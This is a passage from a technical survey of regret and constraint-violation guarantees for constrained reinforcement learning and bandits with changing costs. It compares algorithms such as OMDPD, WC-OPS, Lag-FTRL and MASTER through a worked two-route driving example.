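where λ is the total at the end of the run. For β = 1/(2√K), this becomes

½e^{βλ} + regret ≤ √K.

Regret is therefore at most √K. It is also at least −HK, since no episode's reward exceeds H, so e^{βλ} is at most 2(√K + HK). Taking logarithms gives λ ≤ 2√K · ln(2√K + 2HK). Ding and Lavaei's proof with local budgets uses the same crude lower bound on regret and has a violation rate of K^{3/4} at best, whereas here the bound appears only inside a logarithm.

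No step uses a strict-feasibility margin γ. Zhu and colleagues see this as an important advantage, because an adversary could make γ arbitrarily small, which would make bounds that contain 1/γ arbitrarily large.

Suppose a simplified driver uses OMDPD's penalty weight with β = 0.01 and reacts to it at once. When roadworks begin, the weight must rise from 0.01 to 0.889 before the driver slows down, which takes about 449 units of excess, or 750 fast trips. With Qiu and colleagues' tally, the driver slows down after only 89 units, but the tally falls whenever the driver is under budget, so each new period of roadworks can add another 89 units of excess. OMDPD's weight stays high, which does no harm when fast trips are within budget because the weight applies only to excess.

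The theorem's constants are much larger. For two routes and K = 10,000, the explicit bound on positive violation is more than 50,000, even with the unspecified logarithmic factor set to its most favourable value. The bound drops below the excess of a driver who ignores the roadworks only after about nine million episodes.

Zhu and colleagues also simulate a random environment with five states, three actions and five steps. Over 3,000 episodes, the positive violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In the adversarial case, they draw each episode's costs at random from seven values between −1 and 1, with a budget of zero. The draws follow one fixed distribution, so they don't imitate a change of task. The theorem requires a fixed policy that stays within budget in all 3,000 episodes. Probably no such policy exists if every entry of the cost table was drawn separately, but the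 description doesn't make clear whether it was. Zhu and colleagues don't report regret for the experiment.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

Mannor and colleagues proved that no agent can match the best fixed policy that is feasible on average while keeping its own violation small. OMDPD is compared with the best fixed policy that is feasible in every episode, a requirement that fewer policies meet. Zhu and colleagues argue that a policy that is safe on average can be unsafe in individual episodes, but they don't discuss the impossibility result.

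The two-ending example shows the difference. As before, the fast route costs 0.6 in the first half, and both routes cost either 0 or 0.3 in the second. The rewards are now fixed to fit OMDPD's setting, with the fast route always giving 1 and the slow route 0.2.

The conflict disappears for OMDPD because its benchmark is weaker. The first half limits this benchmark to going fast half the time, so it earns 0.6 per episode with either ending. If routes are free in the second half, it earns 6,000 over 10,000 episodes, while "always fast" earns 10,000. In that case, a driver who goes fast half the time until the midpoint and always afterwards also earns more than the benchmark, without any violation.

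An agent with small positive violation cannot match a stronger benchmark if costs can change arbitrarily. Suppose a coin toss sets the fast route's cost to 0.2 or 0.9 in each episode, and the driver learns the result only afterwards. Going fast with probability above one third adds to the expected positive violation, so to keep the violation small, the driver must go fast with probability at most about one third in nearly all episodes. This earns at most about 0.467 per episode, while the fixed policy that is feasible on average earns 0.636 and the best policy of each episode earns 0.733 on average. Over 10,000 episodes, the driver falls short of these two benchmarks by about 1,700 and 2,670.

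The benchmark may also not exist. If the slow route's cost rose to 0.35 in a single episode while the fast route's cost was 0.9, no fixed policy would be feasible in every episode, and the theorem would not apply.

When the switch is lasting, OMDPD's guarantee is strong on safety but weak on reward. A driver who goes fast a third of the time throughout has no regret against OMDPD's benchmark and no violation. But that driver earns only 0.467 per episode in the first half, when always going fast is safe and earns 1.

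### One algorithm for fixed and for changing costs

"Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms have a √K guarantee if costs come from a fixed distribution and a weaker one if an adversary sets them, and the agent doesn't need to know which case it is in. The first for CMDPs was Stradi, Germano and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, which needs complete tables after every episode. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* presents a successor that needs only what the agent observes along its path. Both algorithms are primal-dual, and with fixed cost distributions their regret and violation are of order √K/γ² with a margin and K^{3/4} without one. With adversarial costs, they require a margin and the agent earns only a fraction of the best feasible reward.

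WC-OPS (Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search), which Stradi and colleagues published in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, has no multiplier. The agent keeps an estimate ĝ of the cost of each state and action. At the n-th visit, where it observes a cost g, it sets

ĝ ← (1 − β)ĝ + βg, with β = (1 + Γ)/n.

If Γ is zero, ĝ is the plain average of all observations. Γ becomes positive when, after t episodes, the total excess the agent has observed passes a threshold of order √t, which is more than randomness alone could explain. New observations then get more weight, so the estimate follows the current costs. The agent uses mirror descent on the rewards to choose among the policies that look safe under optimistic versions of these estimates.

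If the cost distributions are fixed, Γ stays at zero with high probability, and regret and positive violation are both of order √K without any margin. Under adversarial costs, the √K bound covers only cumulative violation, but it holds throughout the run: after t episodes, the violation is at most of order √t. A driver therefore can't go far over budget on the first 3,333 trips and make up for it later. Savings from before a change can still offset an excess after it.

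For the roadworks, this adaptation comes too late. With two routes and K = 10,000, the threshold after 5,000 episodes is about 14,000, far more than the driver could have overspent, so Γ stays at zero and the driver's estimate is the plain average minus a bonus for uncertainty. A driver who takes the fast route as often as this estimate allows uses it on every trip for about 1,500 episodes after the change and exceeds the budget by about 2,300 in the second half. Even a driver who ignored the roadworks would reach the threshold only in runs of at least 900,000 episodes.

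### A fraction of the best reward

Under adversarial costs, the regret bound of WC-OPS compares the agent's reward with ρ/(1+ρ) times the reward that the best fixed policy would earn if there were no budget. (This ρ is unrelated to the step-size parameter in Ding and Lavaei's bounds.) Here ρ is the largest margin by which some policy keeps the cost of each step below b/H, an equal share of the budget, in every episode and at every state and action it may visit.

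The fraction comes from a mixture of policies. Whatever weights the agent puts on past costs, the strictly safe policy has an estimated cost of at most −ρ per step, and any other policy has at most 1. A mixture with weight 1/(1+ρ) on the safe policy and ρ/(1+ρ) on the other one has an estimated cost of at most

−ρ/(1+ρ) + ρ/(1+ρ) = 0,

so it always belongs to the set from which the agent chooses. Mirror descent performs almost as well as any policy that stays in this set throughout, and the mixture earns at least a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of what the other policy earns.

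In the two-route example, ρ is 0.3 because the slow route has zero cost, and the unconstrained optimum is 1. The guaranteed reward is therefore 0.3/1.3 = 0.23 per episode, only slightly more than the 0.2 from always going slow. The proof gives more than the theorem because the mixture also collects the slow route's reward, for a total of 0.385. Going fast 30% of the time would earn 0.44 within the budget, but a driver can rely on this only by knowing in advance that the slow route has zero cost, which WC-OPS does not require.

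As with its predecessor, the fraction is only about 3% for a ten-step trip with a budget of 0.3. It can be zero even when a safe policy exists. For example, a route whose only cost is a toll of 0.2 at one step is 0.1 under the budget, but the toll exceeds that step's share of 0.03. If no other route is safe at every step, there is no reward guarantee, but the violation bound still holds.

Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS in small synthetic environments, with about ten runs per experiment. With fixed distributions, its regret was close to that of Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming method and lower than that of their primal-dual method. Its violation was clearly lower than that of both methods in one experiment and similar in another. With adversarial rewards and fixed cost distributions, it had lower regret than the linear-programming method and similar violation.

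The experiments in which both rewards and costs were adversarial compared WC-OPS only with a greedy method that uses plain averages without confidence intervals and has no guarantees. WC-OPS had lower regret against the fractional benchmark, but in the first of these experiments its violation was about the same as the greedy method's. That similarity would be expected if Γ stayed at zero, because WC-OPS then uses plain averages too.

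### Adapting to mild changes in problems with one state

The best-of-both-worlds guarantee drops sharply if costs change in even a few episodes, because the fixed-cost theorem no longer applies and only the fraction remains. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi et al., February 2026) addresses this for bandits with bounds that grow smoothly with C, which counts only changes in the costs. The agent doesn't need to know C. The benchmark is again the best fixed policy that is feasible on average, but some policy must now stay under the budget by γ in every round.

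The easier case is the one where the agent sees the costs of all actions after each round. It builds its set of apparently safe policies using only the noise part of the confidence interval, so the corruption may push the benchmark out of the set. A mixture that puts weight

α_t = γ/(γ + 2C/t)

on the benchmark and the rest on the strictly safe policy still belongs to the set in round t. The safe policy's slack of (1 − α_t)γ covers the benchmark's estimated excess of at most α_t · 2C/t. As t grows, the mixture approaches the benchmark. Its loss in round t is at most about 2C/(γt), which adds up to C/γ times a logarithm.

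The agent thus has to track a target that changes from round to round. To do this, it mixes a small share of the uniform policy into each mirror-descent step, so that no action's probability gets too close to zero. In the proof, the target changes only about log₂ K times, at the start of phases that double in length. Regret is then of order √K + C/γ, and positive violation is of order √K + C. The same rates hold if the agent sees only the rewards of the actions it chooses, as long as it sees all costs.

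For the hundred spikes, the benchmark's weight in the mixture is 0.68 after 1,000 rounds and 0.96 at the end of the run. For the lasting switch, it is only 0.3 at the end, so the target stays closer to "always slow" than to the benchmark.

If the agent observes costs only for the actions it takes, the corruption part of the uncertainty is C/n for an action it has tried n times. The agent may rarely try the actions that the benchmark uses, so the algorithm begins by trying every action about √K times. Positive violation remains of order √K + C, but regret rises to order √K + C√K. Even for the spikes, C√K is 7,000, close to the most a driver could lose, 8,000. This version also needs a single action that is strictly safe in every round. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They expect that there are two problems, both with C of order √K, where keeping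 positive violation to order √K in one forces regret of a higher order than √K in the other.

### Dynamic regret with changing costs

*Bandits in Flux* (January 2026) uses a stronger benchmark, the best policy of each round, but bounds only cumulative violation. Its primal-dual algorithm observes just the chosen action's reward and cost, raises or lowers a multiplier after every round, and keeps each action's probability above a minimum of order 1/√K. Some policy must have a margin γ in every round. In this report's notation, the dynamic regret is of order

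min{√(B_*K), B_r^{1/3}K^{2/3}},

and the violation is of order √K. Here the agent knows both B_*, the total change in the best policy, and B_r, the total change in rewards. For the lasting switch, √(B_*K) is 115, far below the 2,470 of Ding and Lavaei's margin bound, although that bound also covers problems with many states and changing dynamics.

The part of the bound that contains B_r can't hold in general, because B_r doesn't measure changes in costs. In the coin-toss example the rewards never change, so B_r is zero. A driver who learns the cost only after each trip can go fast at most 54.5% of the time while keeping the total cost within the limit, and earns 0.636 per episode. The best policy for each episode earns 0.733, so the regret is about 970 over 10,000 episodes and grows in proportion to K. The error probably arises because the proof adapts an argument for problems in which only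 the objective changes, where a policy from a nearby episode is still allowed. The example doesn't contradict the part with B_*, since the best policy changes in about half of all episodes.

The theorem also requires a very small step size for the multiplier. With two actions, a margin of 0.3 and K = 10,000, each fast trip during the roadworks raises the multiplier by about 0.000002. A driver who ignored the multiplier until it reached 0.889 would need about 450,000 trips to get there. The second half of the run is long enough for the multiplier to reach that value only when K is above 80 million.

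The experiments use much larger steps. There are 25 actions, whose rewards and costs shift six times, by five positions each time. After a grid search over both methods' parameters, the algorithm had lower total loss and lower violation than a method that uses restarts.

### The results side by side

Every algorithm in the table assumes fixed transition probabilities, and the last three rows concern problems with a single state. The rates omit logarithmic factors and any dependence on the margin or the size of the environment.

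| Algorithm | What may change | Benchmark | Violation counted | Main assumptions | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-SOPS | Rewards and costs | Fixed policy, feasible on average | Positive | Known C | √K + C | √K + C |
| OMDPD | Costs | Fixed policy, feasible in every episode | Positive | Full cost tables | √K | √K |
| Predecessors of WC-OPS | Rewards and costs | Fraction of the best feasible reward | Cumulative | Margin in every episode | √K | √K |
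| WC-OPS, adversarial costs | Rewards and costs | Fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward without a budget | Cumulative | ρ > 0, for the reward bound only | √K | √K |
| WC-OPS, fixed cost distributions | Rewards | Best feasible fixed policy | Positive | A feasible policy exists | √K | √K |
| Stradi and colleagues, all costs visible | Rewards and costs | Fixed policy, feasible on average | Positive | Margin in every round | √K + C | √K + C |
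| Stradi and colleagues, chosen action only | Rewards and costs | Fixed policy, feasible on average | Positive | One action safe in every round | √K + C√K | √K + C |
| *Bandits in Flux* | Rewards and costs | Best policy of each round | Cumulative | Margin in every round, known B_* | √(B_*K) | √K |

No row combines a bound on positive violation with a bound on regret against the best policy of each episode. The coin-toss example shows that no algorithm can guarantee both when costs change arbitrarily. But the coin tosses make B_g grow in proportion to K, so the example doesn't rule out such a guarantee for costs that change slowly or rarely.

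## Algorithms that do not know how much will change

Most algorithms for changing CMDPs take the amount of change as an input. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm needs B and B_*, Non-stationary Triple-Q needs B, and NS-SOPS needs the corruption C. These numbers describe the whole run, so an agent rarely knows them at the start. Researchers have tried to remove the requirement by learning a good setting during the run, by detecting changes as they happen, and by running many copies of an algorithm with different guesses.

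### What a wrong guess costs

The best restart period, (K/B)^{2/3}, balances the error from having little data against the error from outdated data. An agent that uses a guess in place of B gets the balance wrong. For K = 100,000 and a true B of 10, the simple formulas give:

| Guess for B | Restart every | Error from little data | Error from old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,154 episodes | 2,154 | 21,544 |
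| 10 | 464 episodes | 4,642 | 4,642 |
| 100 | 100 episodes | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Guessing the amount of change ten times too low increases regret more than guessing it ten times too high, so an agent that cared only about reward would do better to guess high. Under a cost budget, however, a high guess can make the agent restart too often to learn which actions exceed the budget. The optimistic driver with K = 100,000 needs 169 fast trips to learn that a cost of 0.9 is over the budget. If it restarts every 100 episodes, it never learns this, so it drives fast on every trip and exceeds the budget by a total of 60,000 over the run.

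Triple-Q's drift bonus, which raises reward estimates and lowers cost estimates, also depends on B. If the bonus is too small, the estimates may stop being optimistic, and the agent can keep avoiding a route whose cost has fallen. A bonus that is too large makes high-cost routes appear to have no cost.

The tightening ε, which makes the agent aim below the budget, grows as B^{1/3}. In the earlier Triple-Q example with K = 10^6, the settings for B = 8, with a tightening of 0.05, gave planned savings of 50,000 against an excess of 28,000. Guessing B = 1 would halve the savings to 25,000 and double the excess to 56,000, because the frames would be four times as long and the scale factor η half as large. The driver would end the run 31,000 over budget, even with exact estimates. Guessing B = 2,000 would raise ε to 0.31, more than the margin of 0.3, and the driver would stop going fast.

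### An outer bandit that picks the setting

Wei and colleagues' method, Double Restart Non-stationary Triple-Q, lets the agent learn which guess for B works. It splits the run into epochs of W = K^{5/9} episodes. In each epoch, an outer algorithm called Exp3 picks one candidate value for B, and the agent runs a new copy of Non-stationary Triple-Q with the matching settings. Exp3 is a bandit algorithm for rewards that may change arbitrarily. It keeps a weight for each candidate, chooses at random according to the weights, and raises the weight of a candidate that scores well. With K = 10^6, there are 464 epochs of 2,154 episodes and about nine candidates.

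Cheung and colleagues had already used this "bandit over bandit" idea for problems without constraints, where a candidate's score is simply the reward earned in its epoch. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) still relies on it. In a CMDP, this score would favour the candidates that overspend most, since overspending earns extra reward. Wei and colleagues consider giving an epoch a score of zero if it exceeds the budget, but then a small excess counts the same as a large one. They therefore add a little credit for unspent cost. If R is the epoch's total reward and G its total cost, the score in cost form, before rescaling, is

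(HW − G)/K^{1/9} if G > Wb, and R + (HW − G)/K^{1/9} otherwise.

The table shows how the two routes score under the three scoring rules when K = 10^6 and the fast route has a cost of 0.9. All figures are averages per episode.

| The driver goes fast | Cost | Reward only | Zero if over budget | Wei and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 40% of the time | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.14 |
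| One third of the time | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Never | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The score depends on the epoch's observed cost, which is random. A driver who aims exactly at the budget would exceed it in about half of all epochs and lose the credit for reward each time. Tightening prevents this by lowering the expected cost of an epoch, which with ε = 0.05 is 108 below the budget, or more than five standard deviations.

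### Where K^{8/9} comes from

The regret bound is of order K^{8/9} when B is unknown, compared with K^{4/5} when the agent knows B. Three errors determine the K^{8/9} bound. Each copy of Triple-Q has an error of order W^{4/5} in its epoch, so the total over K/W epochs is of order K/W^{1/5}, which shrinks as epochs get longer. The error of Exp3 grows with epoch length because it gets only one score per epoch. In total cost, this error is of order K^λ√(KW), where 1/K^λ is the weight on unspent cost. That weight also distorts the choice between candidates, which reduces reward by up to K^{1−λ}. With λ = 1/9 and W = K^{5/9}, all three errors are of order K^{8/9}.

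The average regret per episode then shrinks as K^{−1/9}, so halving it takes 512 times as many episodes, compared with 32 times when B is known. The cumulative violation is still zero for long enough runs, but the runs must be even longer, mainly because every epoch has to be long enough for the inner algorithm by itself. In the environment with 10 states, 4 actions, five steps and a margin of 1, the threshold was about 10^52 episodes for a known B of 1. For an unknown B of 1, it is about 10^101 if the constant that the theorem leaves out is 1.

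The candidate values contain the same large constants. For K = 10^6 in this environment, the largest candidate for B is about 3 · 10⁻²⁷. Values this small make a frame longer than the epoch, so the copy would never update its queue and the agent would ignore cost. A usable version would need different candidates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The method also inherits the assumption that change is spread evenly over the frames. Exp3's guarantee compares the agent with the best single candidate for the whole run, so it doesn't ensure that the agent will use a different setting in the epoch when roadworks begin.

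For linear environments, the same construction uses epochs of √K episodes and gives regret and violation of order K^{7/8}, compared with K^{3/4} when B is known. Tightening again brings the violation bound to zero. Wei and colleagues also give a variant based on convex optimisation that restores both bounds to K^{3/4}. The bounds for an unknown budget build on the known-budget violation proof for linear environments, which has the gap described earlier.

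### Detecting change with copies of different lengths

An agent could avoid guessing how much will change by restarting only when its data show a change. For problems without constraints, *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a method that turns a wide class of algorithms for fixed environments into algorithms that do this.

MASTER needs a base algorithm that announces, before each episode, an estimate f̃ of the best reward available. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate must have two properties in a fixed environment:

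- f̃ is at least as high as the best policy's expected reward.
- After t episodes, the average gap between f̃ and the reward the agent earned is at most ρ(t), which typically shrinks as 1/√t.

Optimistic algorithms have both properties. Each property may be off by as much as the environment has changed so far, and it needs to hold only while that change is below ρ(t). This weak requirement lets Wei and Luo avoid the error in earlier proofs for linear bandits.

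The properties can fail in two ways when the environment changes. If the policy in use gets worse, the agent can observe that it earns clearly less than f̃. If a policy that the agent rarely tries gets better, the agent does not notice. MASTER therefore starts new copies of the base algorithm from time to time. A new copy has no old data, so it explores again and may find the improvement. If it earns clearly more than the lowest f̃ announced so far, the environment must have changed, and MASTER restarts everything.

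The copies have lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to the length of the current block. In a block of 1,024 episodes, MASTER divides the block into 64 slots of 16 episodes and starts a copy in each slot with probability 1/8, so it starts eight copies of that length on average. When several copies overlap, the shortest one acts and learns while the others pause. Short copies detect large changes quickly but cannot detect small ones. If a copy of length l has regret √l, the copies of each length together add regret of about √1,024 = 32. Using all eleven lengths therefore increases the regret by only a logarithmic factor.

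The resulting dynamic regret is of order min{√(JK), B^{1/3}K^{2/3}}, up to logarithms and an added √K, where J here is the number of stretches between changes. The agent does not need to know J or B. For the lasting switch with K = 10,000, J is 2 and √(JK) is 141. Restarts on a fixed schedule give a larger regret, of order J^{1/3}K^{2/3}, or 585, even when the agent knows J.

The guarantee takes effect only in extremely long runs. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that neither test can trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. With the functions that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion. The thresholds contain the factor 6(log₂K + 1)ln(K/δ), which is about 1,050 for K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Even over the whole run, the agent would have to fall short of f̃ by an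 average of 31 per episode to trigger a restart, although rewards never exceed 1. The paper also finds that the regret bound exceeds K for all runs up to 4 · 10^14 rounds.

In their simulations of bandits that change a few times, methods based on quickest change detection consistently did better than MASTER. These methods come from statistics and are designed to detect a change in a data stream with as little delay as possible. *DARLING* (2026) applies change detection to reinforcement learning more broadly.

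Even in theory, not knowing the amount of change can increase regret. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies bandits whose rewards have little or no noise. In the noiseless case, a single policy can't match the best rate for every variation budget at once, and must lose something of order (K/A)^{1/4} for A actions. Almost all the remaining regret in this case comes from monitoring, since an action can improve while the policy isn't trying it.

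### Why a budget makes detection harder

Ding and Lavaei suggest a version of MASTER for CMDPs as future work. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a theorem that provides one, although a recent paper could easily have been missed.

MASTER's tests would miss the jump in cost when roadworks begin because, like the adaptive restart rule, they check only reward. A CMDP version would have to test costs too. This should be easy for routes in use. With the noise allowance from NS-SOPS, comparing the average cost of recent trips with the old average would reveal the jump after about 16 trips.

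Reward tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose the fast route has always cost 0.9. The experienced copy's f̃ is close to 0.467, but a new copy has no cost data, so it takes the fast route every time and earns 1. MASTER would wrongly detect an improvement in the environment. To avoid this, the test must allow for the extra reward gained by violating the constraint, which is at most H/γ per unit of violation. The thresholds would then probably need a factor of 1/γ, making the test even slower to trigger.

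The new copies also add to the constraint violation. Suppose the base algorithm is Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming method, whose optimistic driver needs 143 fast trips before it starts to mix in the slow route. In a block of 8,192 episodes, copies that last at most 128 episodes would be in control about a third of the time and would always take the fast route. Together they would exceed the budget by about 1,700, even though the environment had not changed. This total still grows only as √K, up to logarithmic factors, but an agent without constraints would lose only reward from the same exploration.

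Other complications have also required changes to MASTER. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) had to alter the test for improvements because its base algorithm adds correction terms to the costs. In *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022) study an objective that is a non-linear function of total reward. Averaging observed rewards gives a biased estimate of this objective, so their tests use exponentials of the values and depend on how risk-averse the agent is. Their setting has no constraints, but the result shows that detection can be adapted when the base algorithm's estimates don't have the usual form.

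### Guessing the corruption

NS-SOPS subtracts an allowance from each average cost, and the allowance contains C/n + C/K after n visits. An agent that does not know C can use a guess Ĉ instead. A larger guess lowers the cost estimates, so the agent may use policies that exceed the budget, which increases violation. A smaller guess raises the estimates, so the program may exclude the best policy, which increases regret.

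To see the first effect, suppose the fast route always costs 0.9, so C is zero, and K is 10,000. With a guess of zero, the driver exceeds the budget by about 300 over the run. With a guess of 3,500, the fast route's estimated cost stays below 0.3 throughout, so the driver goes fast on every trip and exceeds the budget by 6,000.

To illustrate the second effect, suppose the fast route costs 0.9 in the first 1,000 episodes and 0.2 afterwards. Then C is 700. The route's average cost is 0.27, so "always fast" is feasible on average and is the benchmark. A driver who knows C takes the fast route on every trip, with no regret and a violation of 600. A driver who guesses that C is zero treats the first 1,000 episodes as reliable evidence that the route has a high cost. This driver exceeds the budget by only about 100, but takes the slow route on about 1,200 trips and loses about 950 in reward.

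Stradi and colleagues state the same two results. An underestimate leaves the violation bound at √K + C but makes regret grow linearly with C, and an overestimate raises the violation bound to √K + Ĉ. The second formula implies that an overestimate makes the algorithm less conservative, although they say it makes the algorithm "too conservative". The driver with a guess of 3,500 uses the fast route all the time, whereas a conservative driver would use it less.

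### Lag-FTRL: one copy for each guess

Stradi and colleagues avoid choosing a guess by running ⌈log₂K⌉ copies of NS-SOPS, each with a different guess. For K = 10,000, the 14 copies use guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 16,384. If C is at least 1, some guess is between C and about 2C. At a steady cost of 0.9, the copies with the three largest guesses never stop going fast, so the method has to learn to avoid them.

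A master algorithm, Lag-FTRL, gives each copy a weight. In every episode it picks one copy at random according to the weights and runs that copy's policy, and only that copy learns from the result. The master then updates the weights by "follow the regularised leader": it chooses the weights that would have given the lowest total loss so far, plus a penalty that keeps any weight from getting close to zero. With one constraint, the loss of the chosen copy is

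H − (reward earned) + Λ · [estimated cost − b]⁺, with Λ = (H + 1)/γ.

The master divides this loss by roughly the probability of choosing the copy, to make up for the episodes in which it got no information about that copy. A bonus also protects a copy whose weight has dropped, because the copy has had less data to learn from. The estimated cost is the copy's plain average, without the optimistic allowance, so a copy with a large guess can't make its violation look smaller to the master.

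The loss counts only positive violation, so a copy gets no credit for staying under the budget. In the two-route example, Λ is 6.67. At a cost of 0.9, a copy that always goes fast has a loss of 4.0, one that mixes correctly has 0.53, and one that never goes fast has 0.8. The master therefore favors the copy that mixes correctly. If the loss did give credit for staying under the budget, the copy that never goes fast would have the lowest loss, at −1.2.

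The proof must show that no policy can get a lower loss than the best feasible one by exceeding the budget. By the bound on the Lagrange multiplier, each unit of excess adds at most H/γ in reward, and Λ is larger than H/γ. If Λ were too small, the proof would still bound regret but not violation, so the agent must know γ or a lower bound on it.

With high probability, regret and positive violation are both of order √K + C, the same order as when C is known, but the omitted logarithms are much larger. For one state, two actions and K = 10,000, the part of the violation bound that grows with √K is about 43,000 if the hidden constant is 1, while violation can't exceed 7,000. In this example, the bound becomes informative only after about four million episodes.

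Lag-FTRL also doesn't make NS-SOPS respond faster to a lasting change. The master's penalty depends on the copies' average costs. If those averages still include thousands of low-cost trips when the roadworks begin, they stay below the budget through hundreds of high-cost trips, whichever copies the master chooses.

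## What the bounds promise after a change of task

An agent that moves from one task to the next needs a guarantee for each task, but the theorems bound totals over a whole run. Converting these totals into per-task guarantees is simple when the environment stays fixed within each task. In that case, if a run of K episodes consists of J tasks of ℓ episodes each, Ding and Lavaei note that every variation budget, including B_*, is at most of order JH.

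### How long a task must last

Ding and Lavaei's margin bound for finite environments grows as (B + B_*)^{1/3}K^{2/3}. If B + B_* is JH, dividing by K = Jℓ makes J cancel:

average violation per episode ≤ (S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/2}/γ) · (H/ℓ)^{1/3}, up to constants and logarithms.

Average regret has the same bound, which halves when tasks are eight times as long. The bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so if their length is fixed, it is no better after a hundred tasks than after one.

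With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 5 and γ = 1, the factor in front of the cube root is about 412. No episode can exceed the budget by more than 5, so the bound is informative only if

ℓ > S²AH^{11/2}/γ³ ≈ 2.8 million episodes per task.

Tasks must last 2.8 billion episodes for the bound to limit the average excess to 0.5. This calculation ignores logarithms and hidden constants and assumes a total variation of H per switch. A switch that changes the rewards, costs, dynamics and best policy as much as possible has a total variation of 6H, which raises the threshold to about 17 million. With a variation of H and a margin of 0.3 instead of 1, the threshold is about 104 million. An agent may recover much sooner than an upper bound suggests.

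Other theorems scale differently with task length. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment.

| Guarantee | Average per episode | Longer run, same task length |
|---|---|---|
| PROPD-PPO, finite, known margin | ℓ^{−1/3} | No change |
| PROPD-PPO, finite, local budgets, ρ = 1/2 | K^{1/12}ℓ^{−1/3} | Bound gets worse |
| PROPD-PPO, linear | K^{1/12}ℓ^{−1/3} | Bound gets worse |
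| Triple-Q's linear counterpart, before tightening | ℓ^{−1/4} | No change |
| NS-SOPS | K^{−1/2} + C/K | Tends to C/K |
| MASTER (regret only, no budget) | ℓ^{−1/2} | No change |

The factor K^{1/12} grows slowly, doubling only when the run is 4,096 times as long. Longer tasks may not help NS-SOPS at all. For example, if the fast route's cost alternates between 0.2 and 0.9 in tasks of equal length, C/K is 0.35 for any task length ℓ. With tasks of fixed length, the tightening in Wei and colleagues' Non-stationary Triple-Q eventually exceeds any margin, as it does under a steady drift, and the guarantee of zero cumulative violation no longer holds.

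The last row shows that abrupt switches alone do not make the cube-root rate unavoidable. Wei and Luo's regret bound of √(JK) is ℓ^{−1/2} per episode, so making tasks four times as long halves the bound on average regret. PROPD-PPO has the slower rate because it restarts on a fixed schedule, whether or not a switch has occurred. MASTER's advantage is still only theoretical, because its tests are too slow for runs of practical length.

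### The price of an unannounced switch

Some loss after a switch is unavoidable. Suppose the fast route costs 0.2 until roadworks begin one night and raise its cost to 0.9. The driver chooses the next morning's policy from data that would be identical if the roadworks had not begun. If the policy goes fast with probability p, its expected cost is 0.9p, which exceeds the budget by

max(0, 0.9p − 0.3).

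Only a policy with p ≤ 1/3 avoids exceeding the budget at all. Before the roadworks begin, however, going fast a third of the time earns 0.467 per episode, which is 0.533 less than the 1 earned by always going fast. A driver who always goes fast exceeds the budget by 0.6 on the first morning of the roadworks.

Over 5,000 trips at the low cost, the insured driver gives up 2,667 units of reward to avoid an excess of 0.6. This makes sense only if one unit of excess does as much harm as losing 4,444 units of reward. The trade-off is bad if the cost is fuel, but possibly good if it is the risk of a fatal crash.

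Frequent switches force a loss on any driver. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each task sets the fast route's cost to 0.2 or 0.9. In the first episode of a task the driver knows nothing about the result. If the driver goes fast with probability p, the expected regret against the best policy for that episode is

½ · 0.8(1 − p) + ½ · (0.267 − 0.8p) = 0.533 − 0.8p,

and the expected excess is at least ½(0.9p − 0.3) = 0.45p − 0.15. Multiplying the excess by 16/9 and adding it to the regret makes p cancel and leaves 0.267. In every other episode this weighted sum is at least zero, because a unit of excess gains at most 0.889 in reward. Over the whole run,

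regret + (16/9) · positive violation ≥ 0.267 J.

If tasks have a fixed length, J grows in proportion to K, so regret and positive violation cannot both grow more slowly than K. For K = 10,000, the right-hand side is 2,667 with one-episode tasks and 27 with 100-episode tasks. The one-episode case is the earlier coin-toss example, and it illustrates a remark in *Bandits in Flux* that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret are unattainable without additional assumptions. The argument for positive violation doesn't extend to cumulative violation, since six fast trips at the low cost save enough to offset one first morning of roadworks.

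Noise increases the excess that builds up before the driver notices a change. Suppose each trip costs either 0 or 1, and the fast route's average cost rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + Δ. The driver can detect the rise only when the standard error of the recent average, about 0.46/√n after n fast trips, has fallen to about Δ. That takes about 0.21/Δ² trips, by which time the total excess is about 0.21/Δ. A rise of 0.1 takes about 21 trips to detect and adds 2.1 units of excess, while a rise of 0.01 takes about 2,100 trips and adds 21. The total excess is largest when the driver can barely detect the rise by the end of the task. It is then of order √ℓ, which suggests that ℓ^{−1/2} is about the best average rate possible.

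### Tasks that return

Tasks can recur, as roadworks often do. The restart methods discard what they learnt about a task, so when it returns they have to learn it again to regain safety. Their bounds are therefore the same for alternating J times between two tasks as for meeting J different ones.

Suppose roadworks come and go 20 times, lasting 5,000 trips each time. A driver who starts afresh whenever the roadworks return, with the usual optimistic confidence interval, exceeds the budget by about 610 each time, or 12,200 in total. A driver who keeps a separate record for roadworks and reuses it exceeds the budget by about 2,650 in total, and by 67 during the last spell. In general, keeping a separate record for each of n recurring tasks replaces √(JK) with √(nK). But the driver must know which record applies. During roadworks, relying on the record from normal trips is worse than having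 no memory, because the fast route looks safe and the driver keeps taking it.

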